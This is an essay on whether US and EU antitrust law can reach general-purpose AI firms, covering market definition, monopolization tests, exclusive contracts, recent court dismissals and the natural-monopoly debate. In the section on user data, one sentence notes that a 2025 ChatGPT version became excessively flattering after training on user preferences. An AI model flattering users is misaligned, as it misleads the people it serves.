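# Can Antitrust Law Reach General-Purpose AI Systems?

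## What antitrust law forbids and why general-purpose AI is a hard case

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids monopolization and anticompetitive agreements and mergers. It is mainly concerned with market power, a firm's ability to raise its price, lower its quality or exclude rivals without losing too much business. Courts and agencies look for that power within a relevant market, which consists of the products in a given area that buyers treat as close enough substitutes to limit one another's price increases or quality cuts. For example, the only baker in a remote village may have market power over bread there but not over other products.

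A general-purpose AI system fits this scheme awkwardly because it is one product that performs many unrelated tasks, such as writing, coding, search and research, for the same user. The companies that develop and sell these systems (AI firms) therefore compete in many markets, and their systems become more useful to each user as they learn about that user. This raises the questions of whether a law that judges power one market at a time can reach AI firms, and whether breadth is itself a legal problem or only a fact for a judge to weigh. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) raises a similar concern about statutes from an age of railroads and manufacturing, and finds that regulators and courts have so far produced more questions than answers.

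### The statutes

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and the Clayton Act in 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of these laws that Congress wrote them in general terms and left courts to decide case by case which practices are illegal. Their prohibitions don't depend on a particular technology.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing between competitors is automatically illegal, while courts judge most other agreements by their effects and the parties' market power. AI firms already worry that coordinating with rivals on safety, for example by agreeing to pause development, could expose them to a claim that they had restricted output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines this risk, which has little to do with the breadth of the firms' AI systems.

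Section 2 matters more here because it applies to a firm acting alone. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023) covers anyone who shall "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade. Market definition is so important because the words "any part" require a plaintiff to name the part at issue.

Section 3 of the Clayton Act forbids sellers of goods from requiring buyers to avoid a competitor's goods as a condition of sale, where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. Plaintiffs also use it against tying, which is selling one product only on condition that the buyer takes another. Section 3 covers goods but not services, so a challenge to an AI system that customers use through an online subscription would probably have to rely on the Sherman Act.

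Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars mergers and acquisitions that may substantially weaken competition or move the market toward monopoly. It applies to an AI firm that enters the legal software market by buying a legal software company, but not to one that enters by training a better model, because that firm hasn't acquired another company.

The European Union's nearest counterpart to section 2 is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits "any abuse" of a dominant position that may affect trade between member states (European Union, 2016). It gives four examples of abuse: imposing unfair prices or other unfair terms, limiting production or technical development in ways that harm consumers, treating equivalent trading partners differently so that some suffer a competitive disadvantage, and making a contract depend on unrelated extra obligations.

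### Power and conduct

To prove monopolization under section 2, a plaintiff must first show that the defendant has monopoly power, a high and lasting degree of market power, in a relevant market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a primer for members of Congress, courts typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60% together with substantial barriers to entry. The plaintiff must also show exclusionary conduct, meaning that the firm gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals through something other than a better product or better business judgment. A firm that does not yet have a monopoly can also be liable for attempted monopolization if it comes dangerously close to one through exclusionary conduct.

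The standard statement of the test comes from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966). Grinnell controlled three companies that sold central-station alarm service, in which sensors in a customer's building alerted an office, staffed day and night, that could send guards and call the police or the fire department. Together the companies had over 87% of the national business in stations that insurance underwriters had accredited. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that share high enough to justify a finding of monopoly. It then distinguished the willful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power from growth that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Such growth is lawful, however large the firm becomes.

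The defendants plainly failed the conduct test. They had agreed which services and territories each would stay out of, and two of them had bought the stock or assets of 30 alarm businesses. The Court therefore did not need to explain how a judge should distinguish a superior product from an exclusionary tactic that comes with one. Later courts have had to draw that line themselves, and they will have to draw it often for AI firms, which change their products every few months.

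Still, under the rule, an AI firm does not illegally monopolize a market merely by training a system good enough to displace a dozen existing products. A firm may also lawfully gain monopoly power through lucky timing. But the rule covers maintaining power as well as acquiring it, so a firm that won its position fairly can break the law in defending it. For example, if the firm paid every phone maker to keep rival assistants off new phones, the quality of its own assistant would not settle whether it had broken the law.

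The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, also accept that a firm may win a dominant position through its own skill and that less efficient rivals may disappear as a result. The Commission first asks whether the firm is dominant in a relevant market, then whether its conduct distorts competition, and finally whether any justification the firm offers holds. A firm is dominant if it has enough economic strength to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors and customers. Dominance is a yes-or-no finding, whereas market power comes in degrees.

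EU law differs from US law in its thresholds and in what follows once a firm crosses them. In all but exceptional cases, the European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance by itself. It considers dominance below 40% unlikely but possible, for instance where customers depend on the firm. High shares are weaker evidence in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because they may not last, but shares that stay stable remain good evidence even there. This could matter a good deal for AI, where a lead of a few months can look like a monopoly if shares are measured at a single point in time.

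A dominant firm in Europe also has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The Commission need not prove that the firm meant to do so or that consumers have already suffered direct harm. It generally treats launching or improving products as competition on the merits, but it also considers the other circumstances, particularly whether the firm relied on resources that come with being dominant.

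US and EU law differ most sharply on price. Article 102 covers exploitation of customers as well as exclusion of rivals, so an AI firm with a dominant assistant could in principle face a European case for charging unfairly high subscription fees. US law has no equivalent, and a firm that gained its monopoly lawfully may charge as much as customers will pay. US law is broader in another respect, because it covers attempts to gain a monopoly, while Article 102 applies only to firms that are already dominant. A fast-growing AI firm with a 35% share and aggressive tactics may therefore fall below the usual range in both systems. A US attempt claim would be hard to prove at that share, but Article 102 has no equivalent offense.

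### Capability, context and breadth

General-purpose AI systems are built on foundation models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, describes a foundation model as a very large AI system trained on vast and varied data to perform a wide range of general tasks. Developers adapt these models to particular uses, connect them to other software, and increasingly sell them as agents that can plan and carry out a series of actions with limited supervision. AI assistants are spreading across search, commerce, office software and communications, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization.

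A consultant, for example, tells an AI assistant to arrange a visit to a new client. The assistant reads the consultant's mail, finds the agreed dates and a complaint about early flights, and books a midday flight and a hotel near the client's office. It drafts a services contract on the terms the consultant used last year. When the client sends its records in an odd format, the assistant writes a short program to convert them.

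Two things made this possible. One is capability, the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them, which here included booking travel, drafting a contract and writing code. The other is context, the information a system has about a user or business and what it can access on their behalf, such as memory, files, messages and connected accounts. A stranger opening the same assistant for the first time would get the same capability but no context. If the consultant switched to an equally capable rival, the new assistant would have no information about the early flights or last year's contract until the consultant transferred it or built it up again.

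Tasks differ in how much knowledge of the user they require. Converting a file takes almost none, while drafting a contract on the user's usual terms takes a lot. An AI firm's hold on its users may therefore be weak for one task and strong for another, even though a single subscription covers both.

A third idea, breadth, is the number of separate markets in which one system is a usable substitute for existing products. It is easy to confuse with capability. An assistant that drafts contracts too flawed to use has some capability in law, but this adds nothing to its breadth. If an assistant that already competes with coding tools becomes twice as good at coding, its capability increases but its breadth stays the same. For antitrust purposes, breadth increases only when buyers in another market start to regard the system as a real alternative.

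Substitution can happen on either side of the sale. Customers may replace many specialist products with one system. The consultant, for example, might cancel a travel service, a contract-template library and a coding tool, and keep only the assistant. An AI firm may also turn the same system to a new task cheaply. A maker of tax software that wants to enter translation has to build a new product, while an AI firm may find that its existing model already translates well and needs only an interface and some further training on specialized text.

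Seller-side flexibility has limits. A model may be ready for a market long before the firm has the licenses, sales staff, integrations with other companies' software or customer trust that the market requires. For example, a system that can explain a prescription cannot lawfully write one. Every AI firm with a comparable model also has this flexibility, so if one can enter a market cheaply, its rivals can too.

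### Power over what?

Market power is power over a particular market, so how a court defines that market can decide a case before anyone discusses conduct. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1956 decision in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* According to the Court, du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane accounted for less than 20% of sales of flexible packaging materials. The majority chose the wider market, and du Pont won. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, agreed that the case "turns upon the proper definition of the market".

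Cellophane had one broad use, wrapping, but a general-purpose AI system has no single use that could define its market. It may replace a coding tool for one buyer and a travel service for another, but nobody replaces a coding tool with a travel service. The usual reasoning groups products that buyers switch among, so coding and travel remain separate markets, with the same AI firm in both.

Suppose that firm has 30% of sales in coding tools, 25% in search, 20% in travel booking and similar shares in ten other markets. None of these shares is close to 60%, or even 40%. A judge cannot add them together, because they are percentages of different markets. Now suppose the judge recognizes a single market for general-purpose assistants with four sellers. The same firm, with the same customers and revenue, might hold 65% of it. Courts have tools for choosing between these market definitions, including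 the hypothetical monopolist test and the cluster market, but neither was designed for general-purpose assistants. The test asks whether a sole seller of a group of products could profitably raise the price a little. A cluster market groups products that buyers purchase together even though the products do not replace one another.

AI products may also compete with products that contain no AI. In comments to regulators, ICLE warned against treating "the AI market" as a single market, since the label covers many distinct goods and services, some of which buyers can replace with ordinary software or other non-AI products. AI firms also supply the businesses they compete against. A small company may build its coding tool on a model it rents from an AI firm that sells its own coding assistant. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites remarks by Melissa Holyoak, made as an FTC commissioner, on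 how this double role across sectors leaves market definition unclear.

Enforcers have mostly been able to start with a firm's power in an older market. Perkins Coie's *The Bug* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reviewed cases about the distribution and deployment of AI and found that they addressed market power that firms allegedly already held. In such a case, the authority can define the older market first and then ask whether the firm used its power there to gain an advantage in another market, a practice called leverage. It does not have to decide whether the AI system is itself a source of power.

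Writers take three positions. The first is that existing antitrust law is enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) defends this view for data, calling current US law a flexible framework for policing exclusionary conduct by firms that control key data, if the problem arises. The second is that broad capability increases competition, because one system can challenge established firms in many markets and because, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue, developers can cheaply match the best model about six months later. The third is that market-by-market law misses power that comes from breadth itself. *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane 2024) goes further, predicting that general-purpose technologies will erode the assumptions behind antitrust law.

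## The view that existing antitrust law is enough

People who think existing antitrust law is enough argue that a plaintiff has to prove power and exclusionary conduct in only one market and can ignore the rest of the defendant's business. A department store that illegally monopolized shoe sales in its city would be liable even if it also sold lamps. By the same reasoning, an AI firm that illegally shut out rival coding tools would be liable no matter how many other markets its system competed in.

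Some supporters of this view expect AI to increase competition, while others expect serious abuses. They all think courts can deal with any abuses using existing legal concepts.

### Old questions for a new technology

In *How does competition policy need to change*, the economist Catherine Tucker (2024) calls the traditional tools "robust" to the arrival of AI. She treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. Because AI has so many uses, she thinks the question of how competition policy should respond to it is too vague. She argues that an authority should instead ask, industry by industry, whether customers have enough alternatives to keep a firm in check.

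Her example is ride-sharing. Travelers arriving at an airport once had little choice of taxi firm or fare. Uber and Lyft rely on AI to predict demand and match drivers with riders, but drivers and riders can easily switch between the two apps, so competition increased wherever both apps operate. In a city with only one app, the authority would ask the same question but might reach a different answer.

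Tucker, who has consulted for many technology companies, is less convincing on costs. She expected the high cost of building and running AI to last only briefly. Yet Giovanna Massarotto (2026), in *The Meaning of AI and Its Implications for Antitrust Law*, notes that Google planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, about double the previous year's, as it raced to build AI data centers. A wrong forecast would not undermine Tucker's point about the law, because if entry stays expensive, a plaintiff can cite the expense as a barrier to entry, which is already part of proving monopoly power.

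Massarotto, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, draws on history to assess three antitrust worries about AI: concentration among large technology companies, pricing algorithms that collude, and algorithms that favor their owner's products. None is new. IBM's computers and AT&T's telephones raised similar concerns about concentration, and lawyers have argued for about a century over firms that match each other's prices without an agreement. She argues that computers and the internet may have been more disruptive than today's AI, and neither forced antitrust law to change its core values. She still thinks enforcers must adapt how they apply those values and learn more computer science.

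This is a good answer to the claim that AI is too new for antitrust law, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is too broad. Many companies sold the products that computers and the internet made possible, whereas a general-purpose AI system puts one company's product into many of those markets at once. Massarotto does not discuss that difference.

Enforcers have also planned to use existing law. In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. They named three risks: that a few companies would control key inputs such as specialized chips, that large digital firms would extend or entrench their existing power, and that partnerships and investments would neutralize competitors. They promised to use their "available powers"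 before any harm became irreversible. They also said they would examine lock-in and closely scrutinize any claim that making AI products work together requires sacrificing privacy or security. Courts may not agree that the authorities can do everything they thought they could.

Gail Slater, a former head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, made a similar argument in a 2026 essay. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes her view that AI could in theory trigger "nearly every classic antitrust issue" in a single ecosystem. Her example is a dominant cloud provider that favors its own AI products through pricing, better access to computing power, bundling or technical integration. Lawyers already have names for these practices, but a plaintiff would not necessarily win. Some of the issues Slater lists, such as network effects and rapid technological change, are market conditions rather than offenses.

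### Building a case against an AI firm

A hypothetical AI firm sells an assistant in thirteen markets. It has 10% to 30% of sales in twelve of them and 70% in the other, AI coding tools sold to US businesses. It gained that lead with a better model. It then paid the makers of the most popular code editors, the programs in which developers write software, to sign three-year contracts that bar rival assistants. A smaller coding-tool company sues under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

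The plaintiff would choose coding tools as its market, because the firm's share is highest there and the contracts affect that market. It would need evidence that few businesses would respond to a price increase by going back to editors without AI or hiring more programmers. It would not need to define the other twelve markets or say whether general-purpose assistants form a separate market.

Antitrust cases often fail because the plaintiff does not establish a relevant market. A federal judge in Washington State dismissed claims against a cloud computing company for this reason in December 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026). Particle Health had more success against the software company Epic Systems by relying on a familiar market, electronic health records. A New York judge allowed its monopolization and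 leveraging claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025).

The plaintiff would next have to show market power. A 70% share would usually be enough in a US court if barriers to entry protect it. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) suggests that one such barrier is the difficulty business customers may have in leaving an AI provider once they have built its system into their workflows, compliance systems and staff training. The firm would reply that leads in AI can disappear within months, so the plaintiff would want to show that the 70% share had survived several rounds of new models from competitors.

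The plaintiff would be challenging the exclusive contracts, not the better model. Alex Slawson explains in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* (*Texas Intellectual Property Law Journal*) that even a monopolist may generally sign exclusive contracts, but that they become illegal when they close off so much of the market that competition suffers. The plaintiff could rely on the Google search case, in which the government alleged that Google paid Apple $18 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In 2024 the court held that Google's agreements with Apple and other browser providers were illegal exclusive dealing. Search engines improve with use, and the payments denied rivals the use they needed to improve.

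The plaintiff would have to prove that the contracts harmed competition, not just its own sales. If the editors under contract reach 60% of developers, for example, rivals lose those customers and the feedback that would have helped them improve. Higher prices or slower improvement since the contracts began would strengthen the case.

The firm would then defend the contracts as efficient, perhaps by arguing that its assistant works better when an editor's maker designs the whole program around it. Slawson quotes a leading treatise under which conduct that hurts rivals is exclusionary if it doesn't benefit consumers, isn't necessary for the claimed benefit, or does harm out of proportion to that benefit. The plaintiff would argue that the contracts are unnecessary, because an editor's maker can integrate one assistant closely without promising to exclude the others. If the plaintiff won, the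 judge could cancel the exclusive terms and leave the firm's other twelve businesses alone.

By the same method, the firm would not be liable if it had signed no exclusive contracts, or if it held only 25% of each of the thirteen markets. Defenders of existing law accept the first result because customers chose the better product. They also accept the second, which their critics dispute, because most of each market buys from other firms.

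### Refusals to deal and the problem of motive

If the firm had signed no exclusive contracts, but had rented its model to rival coding tools and then cut them off, the plaintiff would have a much harder case to make. This would be a refusal to deal, and firms are generally free to choose their customers.

The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts. The company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, withdrew from a joint pass with the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, or even to accept vouchers worth the tickets' full cash value. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it, because a jury could conclude that the company had given up short-term profit to weaken a competitor.

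Slawson draws the current test from a later case against Facebook. Under that test, the monopolist must have ended an earlier, voluntary and presumably profitable relationship. It must still sell the product to other, similar customers. Its decision must also suggest that it sacrificed short-term profit to harm competition. The court read this last requirement strictly, requiring a predatory motive to be the "only conceivable rationale" for the refusal.

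Slawson applies the test to a hypothetical Microsoft that dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft cut off every AI developer except OpenAI while it had computing power to spare, a plaintiff would have an easy case. If it moved that computing power to its own models and they improved substantially, Microsoft would easily win. If its models barely improved, Microsoft could still cite the improvement as its reason, and it would probably win under the strict reading.

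Evidence of motive may also become scarcer. Tucker points out that authorities often rely on what executives write, as when the government used Bill Gates's worried emails about Netscape's browser against Microsoft. As companies hand more decisions to software and let AI write more of their documents, enforcers will have fewer such emails. She concludes that this will make enforcement harder, even though she considers the antitrust tools sound. The problem is worse for refusals to deal, where the plaintiff's case depends on motive, than for exclusive contracts, which are written documents.

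Slawson therefore only partly supports existing law. He thinks it can handle a platform owner that forces its chatbot on users and blocks other chatbots, but he expects trouble applying it to AI agents that a company builds deeply into an operating system. He wants Congress to make monopolists liable for refusing new customers as well as cutting off old ones, and to accept clear and convincing evidence that predation was one of several motives. He would require AI firms to tell regulators how much computing power they used in training and how their models performed in tests. He would also limit the length of contracts that trade computing power for exclusive use of a model, scrutinize mergers between suppliers and AI firms more closely, and stop AI firms from paying platforms for preferential treatment.

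If all this failed, he would consider a tax that rises with a firm's market share. He thinks it could be especially important for AI because an AI monopoly, unlike an ordinary one, "could span many different markets". Breadth is therefore part of his reason for one of his most drastic proposals, even though his article leaves market definition aside.

### Two dismissals in September 2026

In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, ChatGPT subscribers brought a case much like the model above. They alleged a "Consumer Generative AI Market", identified the conduct as an exclusivity clause that let Microsoft control OpenAI's supply of computing power, and identified the harm as inflated prices. They claimed that ChatGPT at one point cost 100 to 200 times as much as competitors per token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure usage.

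Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the ChatGPT subscribers' antitrust suit or send it to arbitration. The subscribers had paid OpenAI, not Microsoft. Microsoft called their injury indirect and speculative, according to Miller (2026) in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*. In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

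Law360's summary doesn't give the judge's reason, so it is unclear how much the ruling counts against the view that existing law is enough. If the judge accepted Microsoft's argument about indirect injury, the problem was who sued, and a government agency could still challenge a similar clause. If the judge rejected the alleged market, that would be more serious for this view, because a plaintiff suing over a general-purpose assistant would naturally allege a market for consumer generative AI. For comparison, xAI's suit against OpenAI and Apple survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, though the judge didn't explain why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

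The second dismissal came on September 30. The education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media had argued that Google used its power in search to obtain their content for AI-written summaries without paying. Judge Amit Mehta, who also presided over the government's search case against Google, ruled that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. According to Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, the ruling highlights a gap between worries about monopoly power and what federal law covers. Defenders of existing law could answer that power and harm have never been enough to establish a claim without anticompetitive conduct. But the result shows that a plaintiff can suffer losses from the AI product of a company as powerful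 as Google and still have no antitrust claim.

AI firms seem to think antitrust law reaches them. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit that AI users have already brought against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. But neither dispute concerns the breadth of one firm's system.

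### Can courts act in time?

Antitrust cases take years, while AI firms release new models every few months. Slawson warns that a firm with exclusive contracts could use the extra customers they bring to improve its product, and could have an insurmountable lead by the time it loses in court.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar case in web browsers. Netscape released its browser in December 1994 and won three-quarters of internet users within four months. Microsoft then gave away its own browser with Windows and restricted Netscape's distribution. The government eventually won *United States v. Microsoft*, but Netscape's business had already collapsed.

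One reply to the objection that antitrust cases are too slow is that judges can fit remedies to the current market. The government sued Google over search in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Judge Mehta issued the main remedies decision in September 2025. Massarotto notes that Mehta took generative AI into account, and that in December 2025 he clarified what counts as a generative AI product under the order. A slow case can therefore still affect a newer technology. But this one took about five years, longer than ChatGPT had been on the market by then.

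Authorities can act sooner against mergers, because they can review a deal before it closes. Bologa reports that the DOJ is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. In the EU, though, the usual rules cover a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU-wide turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is $150 million.

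The other reply is that fast change weakens monopolies as well as the court cases against them. Chan and colleagues argue that dominant positions in AI may not last as long as they did in browsers, because new models arrive more often and skilled researchers can leave to found competitors. They also think a single winner is less likely because people use different AI products for different tasks. But a press report they cite found that only one in five AI users uses more than one app.

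Costs also favor large companies more than they did in the browser market. Serving another browser user costs almost nothing, but every AI request uses computing power. Google designs its own chips and can subsidize AI with profits from search, while OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing power from companies they compete with. Lower prices benefit customers and are not in themselves anticompetitive, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Fast innovation is therefore a good answer to slow courts when a firm's lead depends on having the best model, but a weaker one when the lead depends on cheaper computing, exclusive contracts or business customers who cannot easily leave, because those advantages can survive a rival's better model.

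## The view that broad capability increases competition

Some writers think breadth is a reason for antitrust authorities to hold back. Because an AI firm can apply one system to many tasks, it threatens established sellers in many markets at once. If the maker of a leading contract-review tool doubles its price, law firms can switch to a general-purpose assistant. The same assistant limits what companies can charge for translation, tutoring and bookkeeping software.

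Several firms own general-purpose AI systems, so an AI firm that displaces the seller of a contract-review tool does not simply take over that seller's market power. If the AI firm doubles the price, law firms can switch to another company's assistant. On this view, a court that treated broad capability as suspicious would discourage the firms best able to challenge established sellers.

The argument works only where these systems can replace specialist products, which varies by task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The argument also requires that several firms can afford to keep building such systems, which is disputed in the debate over natural monopoly.

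### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q1 and Q2, then C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). Water pipes are a standard example, because a second network under the same streets would cost a great deal without supplying more water.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this pattern because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. They also describe a feedback loop in which popular products collect more user data, improve, and attract still more users. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek have also warned about concentration. Proposed remedies include utility-style price regulation and publicly funded competitors.

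Goldstein and Salib disagree in an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, arguing that rivals can follow the leader cheaply, that user data matters less than it once did, and that a little market power may encourage innovation. Both disclose roles at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Salib also co-directs the Center for Law and AI Risk. They want governments to regulate AI for safety but consider antimonopoly rules the wrong tool.

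Following the leading developer is cheap partly because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that this cost halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $350 million a year later. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. If doubling a model's performance takes 1,000 times as much computing power, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach about 79% of the leader's performance. Goldstein and Salib's main example is GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million.

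That comparison understates the follower's costs. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, cites an estimate of about $500 million for DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method without repeating the research. That is a fair defense of the comparison, but a company that wants to stay only six months behind the leader has to keep paying for researchers and computers, not just for one cheap training run.

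Goldstein and Salib also think training costs are less of a barrier when compared with the revenue a model can earn. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, in a year when they expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion. A market of that size could support several competing models. Spending has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing spending is growing fourfold a year. Some of that money presumably pays for answering customers' requests, so the total overstates the cost of entry, but a newcomer now needs far more money to compete at the frontier than in 2023.

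Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts math problems, programming tasks and other exercises with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts it so that successful reasoning becomes more likely. Progress then depends on engineers who can design good exercises. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again for work that a model must learn in the real world, such as an electrician's. Their argument is also stronger for coding, where a computer can check the result, than for planning a wedding, where only the customer knows whether the plan was good.

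Goldstein and Salib draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's argument that firms won't fund risky research without the prospect of extra profit, and have little need to if they face no competitors. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the best balance, because leaders can earn extra profits for a few months before followers catch up. Even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, they would leave it alone for now. That advice depends on followers catching up quickly, since a longer lead would mean a longer period of high prices.

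### Why data may not protect incumbents

Broad capability would be more worrying if data from one market gave a firm the lead in another. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the DOJ that fears of this were overblown. All five authors work for ICLE, which describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan.

The best evidence for this view is the early history of generative AI. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI launched the first really successful chatbot. Midjourney, another startup, became a leader in image generation even though Google and Meta had vast photo collections.

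ICLE attributes this to diminishing returns. Beyond some point, more data adds little, so having enough matters more than having the most. The data also has to be relevant. A new travel company would learn more from the records of a travel site such as Kayak than from Google's general user profiles, and Uber challenged taxi companies before it had any customer data. By the same logic, what an AI firm learns from programmers may help it little when it starts selling travel.

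The research behind the claim about diminishing returns is weaker than the examples. ICLE relies heavily on two literature reviews, one by Tucker and the other by two of the comments' own authors. Its examples also mostly concern entering a market, while data may matter more for staying ahead in one, as it did in the Google search case.

ICLE's policy warning does not depend on settling this question. If authorities kept Google and Meta out of AI because of concerns about the data those companies hold, they would protect OpenAI from some of its best-funded competitors.

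### Rivalry between ecosystems

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion from the deals between AI developers and large technology companies. He teaches law at the University of Southern California, and his author note names no outside funder. He thinks these deals divide the work sensibly because data centers have large economies of scale, which suits big companies, while independent developers are better at inventing models. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Barnett thinks OpenAI might otherwise still be a relatively unknown startup.

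Such a deal could harm competition if it tied the developer to one partner. OpenAI at first agreed to buy cloud computing only from Microsoft, but in January 2025 the companies reduced this to a right of first refusal, and in October they dropped that too. Barnett also cites a report that OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount and taking customers from Microsoft's own AI products.

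He describes the result as competition between ecosystems. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can each combine cloud computing, models and applications, so breadth gives none of them much advantage over the others. Specialized developers compete with them in particular layers, such as models or coding tools.

A common objection is that the market could tip, with a small early lead growing until one firm has nearly all the customers. Barnett answers that market shares in such a young industry are unstable, that companies such as Meta offer free models, and that models for particular industries leave room for several winners. He compares free models with Android, the operating system that Google let phone makers use for free. Android displaced an established leader, Nokia's Symbian, whose share of the world market fell from 37% in early 2009 to 4% five years later. But Android has been the world's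 most widely used phone system ever since, so the example gives little reason to expect a market to stay competitive after a new leader takes over.

Barnett also considers bundling, the sale of several products together. Microsoft can build OpenAI's technology into its Office software, an option that developers without office software lack. He argues that this makes Office better for users, and that antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors. Other companies can also assemble bundles. Google has added Gemini to its office software, Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude to its cloud customers, and Oracle has arranged to offer Gemini to its own cloud customers. Barnett would accept a case against Microsoft if it had used an anticompetitive strategy to exclude rivals at least as efficient as itself.

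This reply works better for Google than for a company that makes only a meeting-notes tool. Such a company cannot build an office suite, and if it partners with one ecosystem, it may lose customers in the others. Four or five ecosystems could compete hard and still leave little room for companies selling a single product. Whether this would hurt buyers depends on how good the specialists' products would have been, which is hard to prove once those companies are gone.

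### How close the competition is

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google performed similarly in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for Anthropic's leading model, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design.

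Different models also lead on different tasks, which matters to a customer who needs a model for only one task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests.

The lead in AI capability changes often. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead changed at least three times between June and November 2026. Claude Fable 5 displaced GPT-5.5 Pro in June, as ProPakistani reported. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place by October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced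 them in November.

These counts somewhat overstate the rivalry, because a company can displace its own model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in a July snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, followed by its Claude Opus 5.5 in October and its Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

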